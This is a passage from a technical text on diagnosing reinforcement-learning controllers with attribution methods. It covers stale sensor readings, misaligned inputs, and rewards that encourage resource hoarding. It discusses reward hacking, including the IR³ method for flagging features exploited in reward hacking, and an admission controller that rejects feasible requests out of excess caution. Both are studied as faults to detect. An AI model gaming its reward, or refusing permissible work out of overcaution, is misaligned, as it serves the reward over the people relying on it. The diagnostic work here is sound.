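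They hold every reading until the longest possible delay has passed, which turns a random delay into a constant one, to which the augmented state applies. On simulated control tasks with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, the agent performed almost as well as one trained with a constant delay of that length. A standard algorithm that ignored the delays did about as badly as random actions. The drawback of holding readings is that even those that arrive early are used as late as the slowest ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023), a theoretical study of delayed and missing observations, instead includes a count of the elapsed delay in the state, along with the last reading and the actions taken since. A policy can then respond to the age of a reading, and an attribution to that count shows how much the age affected the decision.

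Only the total of the delays in observing, computing and acting matters for control, as the 2025 paper points out. Debugging also requires knowing each delay, because a slow sensor, a slow neural network and a slow actuator need different repairs. An engineer can separate the delays by logging when each reading was generated, observed and used, and when the action took effect.

### Replaying the decision in History 1

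For the logged decision in History 1, A's queue contributed +30 blocks and B's contributed −10 before the limits were applied. The calculation did not use the real queue of 5, but the contributions still look sensible because a long queue in A should bring A more blocks.

A replay test brings in the real queue. The engineer runs the same policy on the logged input, with q_A corrected to 5:

50 + 2(5 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 30

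The request drops from 70 blocks to 30. A would have had the 30 blocks it needed, and B would have had 70 when it needed 50, so the stale reading accounts for the whole shortage in B. The request changes by 40 blocks, rather than the 30 given by the attribution, because the test compares the stale reading of 25 with the real queue of 5, while the attribution compares it with the reference of 10.

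A reading can also be stale without being the cause. If A's real queue had been 24, the corrected request would have been 68, and B would still have lacked 18 blocks. Repairing the sensor would have been right, but it would have made little difference to B's customers.

The test requires a correct value, and where to find one depends on the fault. If the readings were delayed, the correct value usually appears later in the same log, so the engineer can shift the readings back to the times when the sensor took them. A frozen sensor never recorded the real queue, but the engineer may be able to reconstruct it from a second sensor or from counters of the traffic entering and leaving the slice. A rough estimate may be enough. For example, when B's queue is 20, B gets the 50 blocks it needs whenever the policy receives a value of 15 or less for A, so the engineer only needs to know that A's real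 queue was no longer than 15.

If the policy uses several past readings from the sensor, the engineer has to correct all of them. Luo and colleagues report that their cooling controller learned to compensate for some sensor miscalibration. If a policy has learned to compensate for a sensor's bias, the physically correct temperature could be the wrong replacement, because the policy would correct it again. The replay should instead use the value that the sensor would have shown in its usual condition.

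### When the background set contains the fault

So far the reference has been a healthy quiet state. Suppose the engineer takes the background set from last week's log instead, that A's sensor was frozen at 25 all week, and that B's queue averaged 10. Before the limits, the base value is now

50 + 2(25 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 80,

and A's queue receives 2(25 − 25) = 0. B's queue still receives −10, which gives the request of 70. The 30 blocks have moved from A's attribution to the base value. If the calculation includes the limit of 70 and every background record has a queue of 10 for B, every coalition yields 70 blocks and both attributions are zero.

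A partly contaminated background set gives A an attribution between 0 and 30. If a share p of the records has A's queue frozen at 25 and the rest have it at 10, A's attribution is 30(1 − p) and the base value is 50 + 30p. A stuck sensor can therefore appear dominant, moderately important or irrelevant, depending on when the background records were collected.

A constant bias disappears from the attribution in the same way. If the sensor reads b too high in both the background set and the decision, A's attribution is 2[(q_A + b) − (10 + b)] = 2(q_A − 10). The bias instead raises the base value by 2b.

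To check for a stale observation, the engineer can explain the same decision twice, once against recent records and once against records from a period when the sensors are known to have worked. If a feature's attribution is large against the records from working sensors and close to zero against the recent ones, with a matching change in the base value, the feature has stayed near its present value for some time. The sensor may have frozen, or the queue may really have been long all week. The raw data should distinguish the two, since the length of a real queue fluctuates.

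### Comparing readings with healthy operation

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions can identify a faulty sensor. They injected 37 faults, including offsets, drift, spikes, dropouts and stuck readings, into a simulated four-legged robot and left its walking policy unchanged. Their method assumes no access to the policy's internals, so they fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy's actions.

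The surrogate splits each joint command into a regular gait and a correction, and each correction into contributions from individual inputs. The method compares each correction with fault-free walking at the same point in the stride, so a bent knee counts as unusual only when the knee should be straight. If a correction differs from this reference by more than two standard deviations, the method raises a sensor's score for pushing the correction further in the abnormal direction and lowers it for opposing it. The sensor with the highest total score is the suspected source of the fault.

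Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the suspected sensor's reading with an estimate of what it would read if it were working, and let the robot walk again. This resembles a replay test, except that the simulation continues, so it shows whether the correction restores walking.

| Method of choosing the sensor | Faults with the right sensor named, of 37 | Episodes with successful walking, of 640 |
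|---|---|---|
| no repair | – | 259 |
| contributions in the surrogate | 27 | 429 |
| gradients of the policy, combined with deviation from healthy readings | 33 | 408 |
| deviation from healthy readings alone | 8 | 248 |
| SHAP values on a surrogate made of decision trees | 5 | 277 |
| true faulty sensor given | 37 | 451 |

Checking only for unusual readings did not help, probably because many healthy sensors also give unusual readings when a robot stumbles. The two best methods combined how unusual a reading was with how strongly it affected the action. The gradient method identified more faults than the surrogate, but that could be due to chance. On two other robots, repairs guided by gradients restored walking more often than those guided by the surrogate.

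The poor result for SHAP is harder to interpret. The tree-based surrogate predicted the policy's actions on clean data as well as the other surrogate did, so accurate imitation does not guarantee useful attributions. However, Ziegler and colleagues caution that the two surrogates also flagged different moments as abnormal, and they did not compute SHAP values on the policy itself. They also selected 10 of the 37 faults after seeing how their own method performed in preliminary tests. The method named the right sensor for 19 of the other 27, so the selection does not explain most of its success. The method has not been tested on a physical robot.

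The method can also run during operation, where it had to detect the fault before identifying a sensor. The robot walked successfully in 382 of 640 such episodes. The method raised no alarm in any of 64 fault-free episodes, some of which included noise or pushes.

### Inputs on different clocks

A comparison with healthy operation fails if the fault was there from the beginning. Jabbari and colleagues found such a case in a video-streaming controller. The controller chooses the quality of the next piece of video, and its reward favours a high bitrate and penalises stalls and abrupt changes in quality. They had added forecasts of the available bandwidth to a reactive controller, which used only past and current measurements.

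Bandwidth and throughput each reached the controller as a list of eight numbers, but the lists covered different periods. Bandwidth had three past values, the current one and four forecasts. Throughput still had its original seven past values and the current one. If both lists run from oldest to newest, the positions compare as follows, in steps relative to the present:

| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
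|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Throughput | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Every number was correct for its own time, so no check on an individual sensor would have found a fault. The team noticed the problem by computing the mutual information between each input and the controller's actions:

MI = Σ p(s, a) log [ p(s, a) / (p(s) p(a)) ]

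Here, s is the category into which an input value falls, such as "high", and a is an action. The sum is zero if the input and action are independent, and it grows as they become more closely related. Among the bandwidth inputs, the forecasts for one and two steps ahead had the strongest relation to the action. For throughput, the strongest relation had shifted to the value from two steps ago.

Jabbari and colleagues conclude that the controller had learned which positions were useful in the bandwidth list and wrongly applied the same pattern to throughput. The table fits this explanation, since position 6 holds the bandwidth forecast for two steps ahead and the throughput from two steps ago. But mutual information cannot confirm it, because it measures how closely an input and the actions vary together over many decisions, while a Shapley attribution divides up one output of the model. In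 the earlier example with correlated queues, any other measurement that rose and fell with them would have as much mutual information with the allocation as A's queue, even if the policy ignored it. A sensor frozen throughout the period would have none, however much its value affected the policy. Moving the throughput values by one position and seeing how the actions change would test the explanation more directly.

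The team redesigned the controller so that bandwidth, throughput and download delay each had seven past values, the current one and four forecasts. The redesigned controller achieved a 9.0 per cent higher bitrate and a 3.4 per cent higher reward than the reactive controller. The version with misaligned lists had gained only 1.8 and 1.7 per cent.

These gains cannot be attributed to the alignment alone, because the redesign also added forecasts of throughput and delay, lengthened the bandwidth history and used a different forecasting model. None of the three controllers compared changed only the layout. Still, the mutual information helped the engineers find a real inconsistency in the input, and correcting it was sensible however much it contributed to the gains.

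### Finding the moment that mattered

A brief sensor fault may do no harm, or its harm may appear much later. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, technical report, May 2026) uses Shapley values to find the moments when a difference between a simulator and the real system made a policy perform worse. It assigns these values to time steps rather than features.

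The method starts from a recorded episode in the real system. For a coalition of steps, it reruns the episode with the simulator's behaviour at those steps and the recorded behaviour elsewhere, and measures how the return changes. As long as the rerun matches the recording, the method reuses the recorded events, including their random outcomes. Once the rerun diverges, the method has to simulate what happens next.

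An episode of 1,750 steps has far too many coalitions to try, so the algorithm narrows the search:

1. Divide the episode into two blocks and treat each block as one player.
2. Estimate the Shapley value of each block from the reruns.
3. Discard blocks whose value per step is close to zero.
4. Halve the remaining blocks and repeat until each contains a single step.

For 1,750 steps, this takes about 11 rounds. It works best when only a few steps matter and they all affect the return in the same direction. If one fault harms the controller and another helps it, their effects can cancel within a block, and the algorithm may discard both.

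Li and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pong. A trained policy scored 21 in the normal game and 15 when the screen went black at 15 steps (the number is ten in an appendix). The method attributed the entire drop in score to two blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, and restoring the picture at those two steps brought the score back to 21. The first blackout did not affect the score until about step 600, so an engineer who examined only the moments just before the lost point would have missed it.

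The comparison with other methods covers episodes of different lengths. Each method ranked the steps, and the researchers removed the blackouts it ranked highest. The figures show how much of the lost score this recovered, averaged over ten runs.

| Episode length in steps | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same method without the narrowing | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
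| SHAP | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The recursive method needed 28 reruns for the shortest episodes and 156 for the longest, while SHAP needed about 1,020 for the shortest. In versions of the platform game CoinRun with altered rewards or movement, the recursive method again recovered the full loss at every length, and SHAP did worse as episodes grew longer.

These results are weak evidence about how well SHAP explains a single decision. The researchers had to adapt SHAP and LIME to time steps, and the adapted versions drew new random events in each rerun instead of keeping the recorded ones. The row without the narrowing also shows that much of the advantage in long episodes comes from the search strategy. But at 300 steps, the version without the narrowing recovered everything while SHAP recovered only 20 per cent, which suggests that keeping the recorded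 events helps as well.

The main practical obstacle is that the method needs a simulator that can return to an exact point in an episode and continue from there many times under altered conditions. This was easy in the experiments because the "real" system was a modified game whose state the researchers could save and restore. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the chiller plants they controlled, and many operators are probably in the same position. Replaying one decision from History 1 takes only the policy and a corrected queue length, but finding out which of a hundred stale readings led to an outage an hour later would require a model of how the queues respond to every allocation in between.

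## Finding a reward that pays for the wrong behaviour

In History 2, the controller receives A's real queue of 5, so a replay test has no reading to correct. The policy requests 70 blocks for A because training rewarded it for spare blocks. This reward is short enough that an engineer could find the fault by reading the formula. Real rewards often have several terms whose combined effect is hard to foresee, so engineers usually start from the controller's behaviour.

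### How hoarding arises

The simplest cause is a reward that does not penalise idle capacity. In the slice controller without the headroom bonus, when both queues are at 10, A needs 40 blocks and B needs 30. Every division that gives A between 40 and 70 blocks therefore scores zero, so training does not favour 40 over 70. A policy that learns to give A 70 blocks does no harm until B's queue grows, unless a third service that the reward ignores could have used the idle blocks.

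Designers have penalised capacity allocation in several ways. *OnSlicing* (2021) sets the reward to the negative of all the bandwidth, processing and memory that a slice uses, and measures any shortfall in performance separately. A video slice that needs 30 frames per second and gets 20 has a shortfall of 0.33. In *DRL-based Latency-Aware Network Slicing in O-RAN with Time-Varying SLAs* (2024), the controller receives a higher reward if it meets its latency target with fewer blocks. *A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance* (2026) penalises only the blocks that a slice holds without using, as a fraction of all the blocks it holds. If A used 30 of its 70 blocks, the penalty would be 40/70, or 0.57, times a weight.

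Other rewards encourage a surplus. *Prompt-Tuned LLM-Augmented DRL for Dynamic O-RAN Network Slicing* (2025) scores each slice by

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Q − T)/T)),

where Q is the measured service quality, T the target and α sets how steeply the score rises. With α = 5, a slice earns 0.50 at its target, 0.73 at 20 per cent above it and 0.92 at 50 per cent above it. The formula contains no charge for the resources this takes. However, the scores of all slices are added together, with a penalty for severe violations, so taking capacity that another slice needs still has a cost.

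A reward can leave out a penalty for good reason. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) simulates a clinic that schedules heart scans for children. For a scenario with more than enough rooms and staff, the researchers dropped the penalty for idle resources because nobody else was waiting for them.

If a reward discourages resource use, the weight on that term matters. *Reclaimer* (Fettes, Karanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that divides processor cores among the small programs that make up a cloud service. The reward is −1 if latency exceeds its limit and otherwise α times the fraction of the permitted cores that the controller leaves unallocated. The paper notes that a small α leads to higher allocations. Suppose the controller has allocated half the permitted cores, runs no risk of a violation, and could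 cut the allocation to 40 per cent. At α = 1, the cut raises the expected next reward if it adds a violation risk of less than 6.25 per cent. At α = 0.1, the risk has to stay below 0.94 per cent.

A headroom bonus causes hoarding once it exceeds the penalty for a shortage elsewhere, which is 0.3 per block in the slice example. With queues of 5 and 20, an even split leaves A with 20 spare blocks and B with exactly what it needs. At a bonus of 0.2, moving one more block to A adds 0.2 to the reward and subtracts 0.3, so the best policy gives A 50 blocks. At 0.4, the bonus in History 2, the best policy gives A 70, the most allowed. Raising the bonus from 0.29 to 0.31 would therefore move 20 blocks from B to A. Rewarding only the first ten spare blocks would limit the hoarding, because A could then gain from at most ten blocks that B needs.

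A fairness term can also stop working as a run goes on. Jain's fairness index, a common choice in networking, is

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the amount that user i has received and n is the number of users. It equals 1 if all have received the same and 1/n if one user has received everything. Suppose two users have each received 10 units of data and the next 10 go to the first user alone. The index falls from 1 to 0.9. If each has already received 1,000 units, the same favouritism lowers it only to 0.999975. An index computed over all past data thus gives the controller less and less reason to treat users equally at any one moment.

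*A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (2025) tested a reward that is larger for each case the sooner a worker completes it. In one scenario, the agent raised its reward by completing only one of two kinds of activity, which did not minimise the average completion time.

### Constant hoarding and the base value

The policy in History 2 returns 70 for every input, so v(C) = 70 for every coalition C. Each marginal contribution in the Shapley formula is 70 − 70 = 0, so both queues receive an attribution of zero. The base value is 70, and the gradients are also zero.

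The same reasoning applies to any constant part of a policy. Attributions split an output into

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the base value. If a constant k is added to every output, every v(C) rises by k. The two k's cancel in each difference v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), so no feature's attribution changes, and the whole of k goes into the base value. Suppose training had produced the ordinary policy plus 10 extra blocks for A in every state. For queues of 25 and 20, before the limits, the base value would be 60, the attributions would still be +30 and −10, and the request would be 80.

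Attributions explain why a decision differs from the average decision, but not why the average is high, so the engineer has to compare the base value with what the slices need. In the quiet state, the two slices together need only 70 of the 100 blocks, so it is unremarkable that the ordinary policy's base value of 50 leaves A with 10 spare. A base value of 70 leaves A with 30 spare blocks and B with none to spare.

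A more direct check is to count how often A has spare blocks while B has too few. Without the bonus, moving a block from A to B in such a state always increases the reward by 0.3. An imperfect policy can still occasionally give either side too many blocks, as the ordinary policy does for B with queues of 10 and 25. A surplus that is always on the same side suggests that the reward encourages it.

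For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In History 2, a log of the reward alone would show the hoarding as an improvement.

A high base value with zero attributions can have other causes:

- The limit may hide a policy that does respond to the queues but whose requests always exceed 70. Explaining the request before the limits would reveal this.
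- Training may have failed and left a policy that always takes the same action, whatever the reward.
- A's sensor may have frozen before engineers collected the background set, which can give the ordinary policy the same base value and zero attributions. Against a healthy reference, its attributions return, while those of the policy in History 2 stay at zero.

### Hoarding that depends on congestion or past shares

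If a policy hoards only in some situations, some feature does receive an attribution. Suppose the controller also observes how many blocks A last held. The table compares four policies when A's queue is 5, B's is 20 and A last held 70 blocks. The reference is the quiet state, with A last holding 50 blocks. The table omits the limits.

| Policy | Request for A | Base value | A's queue | B's queue | A's last share |
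|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 50 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Constant: 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its share: last share + 0.2(q_A − 10) − 0.2(q_B − 10) | 67 | 50 | −1 | −2 | +20 |
| Reserves under congestion: 50 + 2(q_B − 10) | 70 | 50 | 0 | +20 | 0 |

The third policy gives back only 3 of A's 40 spare blocks per step, and the attribution falls on the share A already holds. The fourth gives A more when B is busy, the opposite of what B needs. A's own demand has almost no influence on either policy.

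These patterns can also appear when the reward is correct. A controller should keep its share if every change interrupts the service. A long queue in B may be an early sign that a crowd is arriving and A will soon be busy too. If the queues rise and fall together, B's positive attribution may be an artefact of the conditional method.

Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, studied a controller whose decisions resemble the fourth policy. It admits or rejects requests for new slices in a simulated network of 15 nodes. A separate optimisation program checks whether the network could in fact have accommodated each request. The reward depends on both answers:

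| | Request feasible | Request not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Controller admits | revenue divided by cost, between 0 and 1 | −0.4 |
| Controller rejects | 0 | +0.4 |

After 300 training episodes of 50 requests each, the controller admitted 42 per cent of requests and correctly rejected 29 per cent. It rejected the remaining 29 per cent even though they were feasible, so half of its rejections were unnecessary in this sense. It never admitted an infeasible request.

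Asdikian and colleagues used SVERL, the Shapley framework for reinforcement learning, to explain why the controller rejected feasible requests. Features of the network, such as its connectivity and its free and occupied capacity, had the largest attributions. The requested processing power and bandwidth were among the least important features. Low free capacity mostly pushed the controller towards rejection. They conclude that the policy prevents overload but is too cautious.

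The reward does favour caution. Let p be the probability that a request is feasible and ρ its ratio of revenue to cost. Counting only the immediate reward, admitting earns pρ − 0.4(1 − p) on average and rejecting earns 0.4(1 − p), so admitting is better only if

p > 0.8 / (0.8 + ρ).

For ρ = 0.5, the controller should reject any request that is less than 62 per cent likely to be feasible. The features seem to describe the network mainly through totals and averages, which may not be enough to tell whether a particular request will fit.

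None of this proves that the reward is wrong. Slices stay in the network until the episode ends, so rejecting a feasible request can save room for a more profitable one. Incomplete training could also make a controller too cautious. Asdikian and colleagues did not retrain the controller with a different reward or report whether admitting the rejected requests would have raised total revenue. They also explained only the rejections of feasible requests, so the results do not show whether the same features matter as much when the controller decides correctly.

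The paper attributes the low ranking of the request features to the requests being much alike. This is plausible for bandwidth, which varied from 5 to 10 units per link. It is less convincing for processing power, which varied from 5 to 20 units per node when each node had only 50 to 80. Repeating the analysis with more varied requests would test this explanation.

By contrast, Fettes and colleagues found sensible behaviour when they computed SHAP values for their cloud controller, using 1,000 randomly sampled inputs for two of the programs in a social media service. For both, high latency pushed the allocation up and low latency pushed it down, as an operator would want from a controller that responds to demand.

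Other attributions looked wrong at first. For the web server, high counts of packets received and sent led the controller to allocate fewer cores. Fettes and colleagues explain that these counts rise only after the server has handled requests, not while requests wait in a queue, so very high counts mean the server is working faster than it needs to. For a program that screens images, more requests per second led to more cores, but more memory in use led to fewer, because many images had already been processed and were waiting to be passed on. These explanations fit the attributions, but the researchers did not test them separately.

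A controller can respond sensibly to latency and still hoard cores, because a constant surplus would leave every SHAP value unchanged. The measured allocations are better evidence. The controller used 58.1 per cent fewer cores than Sinan, an earlier learned method, on the social media service and 27.5 per cent fewer on a hotel booking service, without exceeding the latency limit on either. The average tail latency on the social media service was 62 milliseconds, far below the limit of 500, so there may have been room for further savings. But some of that margin may well have been necessary, because queues build up quickly when cores run short. In one demonstration, it took 15 seconds to recover from 10 seconds of insufficient capacity.

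### A saturated fairness term in antenna scheduling

Jabbari and colleagues describe a controller whose wrong behaviour they attribute to the fairness term in its reward. The controller schedules users for massive MIMO, a technique that lets a base station with many antennas serve several users on the same frequencies at once. At each step, it observes the best data rate the channel allows for each user, the total data sent so far for that user and the user's group label, then decides which of the seven users to serve.

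*A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Resource Scheduler for Massive MIMO Networks* (2023) introduced the scheduler and groups users whose channels have little correlation, so that the base station can serve them together. Serving users from different groups at once risks interference, so *SymbXRL* (2026), an earlier analysis of the scheduler, looked at groups instead of individual users to assess whether the controller had learned to avoid this. The reward is half the system's throughput plus half of Jain's fairness index, which is computed from the total data each user has received.

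SIA draws the policy as a graph, with actions as nodes and transitions between them as arrows, and records how often each occurs and what reward it earns. Jabbari and colleagues expected the controller to favour Group 0, which had the best channels. The controller's most likely action gave Group 0 all the resources and earned a reward of 0.73, but giving the group 85 per cent earned 0.80. The higher reward for sharing surprised them, because serving other groups should cause interference.

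Their explanation is that the fairness index quickly approaches 1.0 and then hardly reacts to any single allocation, so the controller favours short-term throughput even though this increases interference. To explain why the controller usually chooses the action with the lower reward, they point out that several groups were present in only 17 per cent of steps. In 72 per cent of those steps, or about 12 per cent of all steps, the controller diverted resources from Group 0.

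The comparison of 0.73 with 0.80 is probably confounded by the state. The controller can divide resources between groups only when more than one is present, so the two averages come from different situations. These may differ in the number of users, the quality of their channels and the time since the start of the run. The following invented figures agree with the reported ones and assume that Group 0 is present in every step:

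| Groups present | Share of all steps | Allocation to Group 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 only | 83% | 100% | 0.72 |
| several | 5% | 100% | 0.85 |
| several | 12% | 85% | 0.80 |

Here, a full allocation earns an average of 0.73 over all steps, and a partial one earns 0.80. But whenever the controller can choose between them, the full allocation earns 0.85 and the partial one 0.80. With other figures, the partial allocation could earn more when there is a choice, so the averages over all steps cannot show which action the reward favours.

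Saturation of the fairness index does not by itself explain why the controller causes interference. Once the index is close to 1 whatever the controller does, only throughput can change the reward, and interference lowers throughput. Serving a second group may add more data than the interference removes, in which case the reward favours doing so and the operator has to decide whether the interference is acceptable. The controller may instead have learned to spread resources early in a run, when the index still responds, and kept doing so later.

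Another result suggests that training caused at least part of the problem. Jabbari and colleagues let SIA override the scheduler whenever past records showed a higher-reward action for the forecast change in conditions. This raised the reward by 12.0 per cent, so the original policy was not maximising its own reward. Some of the gain may come from the forecasts, which the original policy did not have.

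One could remove the confounding by simulating both allocations from the same saved states and recording throughput and interference separately. Retraining with a fairness index that covers only recent data would then test the role of the fairness term.

Jabbari and colleagues claim that traditional feature-importance methods would miss the flaw. A ranking of features would indeed miss it, because it contains no rewards and so cannot show that one action earns less than another. A plain table of average reward by action would have revealed the discrepancy without SIA's symbolic descriptions. SHAP could then have helped by showing which inputs made the controller divert resources in the 17 per cent of steps where it had the option.

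SIA's own scores for single decisions have a similar limitation. In one run, Group 0's share dropped and the data delivered to it fell. The score for delivered data then rose to nearly 0.8, and the scheduler restored the group's share. The score suggests what the scheduler reacted to, but not whether the reaction was good for the network.

### Testing what a controller pursues

Removing an observation shows whether a controller needs it to earn its reward. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to check whether their agents had learned to defend a simulated factory network or defended it only as a side effect of some unintended objective. The reward deducts points for every machine the attacker controls, 10 points when the attacker disrupts the main operational server, and 1 point whenever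 the defender restores a machine.

Against an attacker that explores the whole network, the defender's score normally averaged about −17.7. It fell to −781 without information about which machines the attacker had access to, and to −44.7 without information about which machines the attacker had scanned. SHAP values also ranked the access information above the scan information. Foley and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents have learned that they need to remove attackers from machines.

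The results show that the defender depends on information about the attacker, which makes some unintended objectives less likely. The reward could still be wrong, because a defender that exploited a loophole in the scoring might need the same information, and the experiment measured performance with the reward that was in question. If the agent isn't retrained after the information is removed, some of the drop in performance may also come from inputs unlike any it has seen before.

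The test is more informative about hoarding when hiding the inputs changes nothing. If the engineer hides both queues from the policy in History 2, the policy still requests 70 blocks and earns the same reward. When an allocator can earn its full reward without knowing the demand, either demand hardly matters in its network or the reward is for something other than meeting demand.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward instead. They built three versions of the video game Pong. The first had one ball and the usual points. The second added a ball that gave no reward. The third kept the extra ball but rewarded the agent each time its paddle hit it. The last two versions looked the same on screen. Throughout training, the researchers measured how much each object contributed to the agents' decisions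 by tracing the network's output back to the pixels.

Agents in the third version came to rely mostly on the second ball. When 20 trained agents from each version had to choose between the balls in 100 trials, they usually chose the one they had attended to more. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Since only the reward differed between the second and third versions, the experiment is good evidence that rewarding rebounds shifted both attention and behaviour.

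However, agents in the second version also attended somewhat to the unrewarded ball and sometimes played it. An engineer who saw only these agents might wrongly conclude that they were rewarded for hitting it. Attention to an object can reveal an unintended habit, but finding out whether the reward caused it required comparing these agents with others trained on a different reward. Beylier and colleagues stress the need for such tests and cite a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7 per cent of the claims they based on attention maps.

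Measuring attention throughout training, as they did, would also suit the slice controller. If earlier saved versions of the policy responded to the queues and later ones did not, while the base value climbed to 70 and the reward kept rising, the policy must have learned to ignore demand. If training had simply failed, the reward would not have kept rising.

### When the reward is itself a model

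When designers cannot write down what they want, they sometimes train a model to predict the reward from human demonstrations or preferences. Nobody can read such a reward as a formula, but engineers can compute attributions for it as they would for a policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that this has an advantage over watching a trained policy, because when a policy behaves badly, it is often unclear whether the reward is wrong or the policy has failed to maximise it.

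The researchers trained reward models on simple games in which the true reward was known. In one, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the goal's position is visible only on the screen before the move. Yet gradients showed that the model's predictions depended almost entirely on the screen after the move. The researchers suspected that the model predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with artificial screens. When they removed the goal, the model predicted a reward close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they showed two goals and the agent reached one of them, the model predicted almost 0.

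In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the agent earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the model relied on the ball instead. A network's reward model could similarly rely on a performance counter that already reflects the reward, if its inputs included one.

Such a shortcut doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Agents trained with the faulty grid reward did almost as well as those trained with the true one, even when there were two goals. But the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

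Attributions for rewards measure changes in the predicted reward, whereas behaviour depends on how the reward ranks the available courses of action. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes every attribution 100 times larger but leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where s and s′ are the states before and after the action and Φ is any function of the state, also leaves the best policy unchanged, but features that affect Φ may then receive large attributions. Conversely, a tiny change in the reward can reverse the order of the two best options. A high base value may be harmless in a reward, because adding the same constant to every reward does not affect the best policy in a task that never ends, whereas in a policy such a constant can be the whole problem, as in History 2.

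Michaud and colleagues also tried Shapley values, integrated gradients and other methods, but found they performed poorly in their setting. They recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and artificial inputs to test them, and warn that a result showing no problem could give engineers a false sense of security.

*IR³* (2026) aims to separate features that inflate a reward from those that are always important. It reconstructs a reward as a weighted sum of features and averages each feature's contribution over examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. A legitimate feature such as helpfulness may contribute a lot everywhere, so the method flags a feature only if its average contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above what is typical.

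This kind of comparison would also have helped in the admission study, where nobody compared the unnecessary rejections with the correct ones. But the method requires examples already identified as reward hacking. For a hoarding controller, someone must first have noticed that one slice has idle blocks while another has too few.

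## Splitting the value by reward component

For History 2, the feature attributions for both queues are zero, so an engineer has to infer the headroom bonus from a high base value. If the controller had learned a separate value for each part of its reward, the bonus would appear under its own name. This technique, called reward decomposition, shows which parts of the reward favored a decision rather than which readings influenced it, as feature attributions do. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents it as a promising way to explain controllers in wireless systems.

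### Deriving and learning the component values

Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s when the policy π makes all later decisions. If the reward is a weighted sum of components Rᵢ with weights wᵢ, the definition of value gives

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a),

where E is the average over possible futures. The middle step uses linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the terms depend on one another, as the shortages in A and B do. Each Qᵢ is the discounted total of component i that the policy can expect to collect. The components themselves may be complicated functions of the state. Only their combination has to be a weighted sum.

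Every Qᵢ in this equation refers to the same policy, which is easy to get wrong in training. Common learning algorithms move the estimate for component c towards a target,

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the component's latest reward, s′ the next state and a′ an action in that state. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three ways of choosing a′:

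| Method | Choice of a′ | Policy that Q_c describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | best action for component c alone | one that serves only c |
| drSARSA | action taken during training, sometimes at random | the exploring policy |
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | best action for the sum of all components | the policy in use |

They prove that drQ, when it stores values in a table, converges to the best policy and to the correct component values.

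HRA's error would be serious in History 3. From the next step on, the value for A's shortages would be based on 70 blocks for A, and the value for B's shortages on 70 for B. That adds up to 140 blocks, so neither value would predict any further shortage, even though the network is 20 blocks short.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same error in a small grid world. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and walked into the wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while the gold value of every other action included gold bars that the agent could still fetch but never did. The grid was small enough to compute the exact component values. Neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA came close to them, but HRA's estimates remained far off.

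An agent can perform well even if its component values are wrong. Septon, Huber and colleagues used HRA to produce the explanations in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). They checked in a driving task that agents learned about as well with decomposition as without it, but this doesn't show that each component's value matched what the agent would receive. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) avoids the problem by computing every component's target with the action that has the highest summed value, as drQ does.

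### Comparing two actions

To explain why a controller prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values of one from those of the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

They call the list of these differences the reward difference explanation. A positive Δ_c favours the chosen action, and a negative one favours the alternative.

Suppose A is the low-latency slice and B is the high-throughput slice. We can call the penalty for a shortage in A "latency" and the penalty for a shortage in B "throughput". The table compares giving A 70 blocks with giving it 50, using one-step values that include the weights.

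| History | Component | 70 blocks for A | 50 blocks for A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
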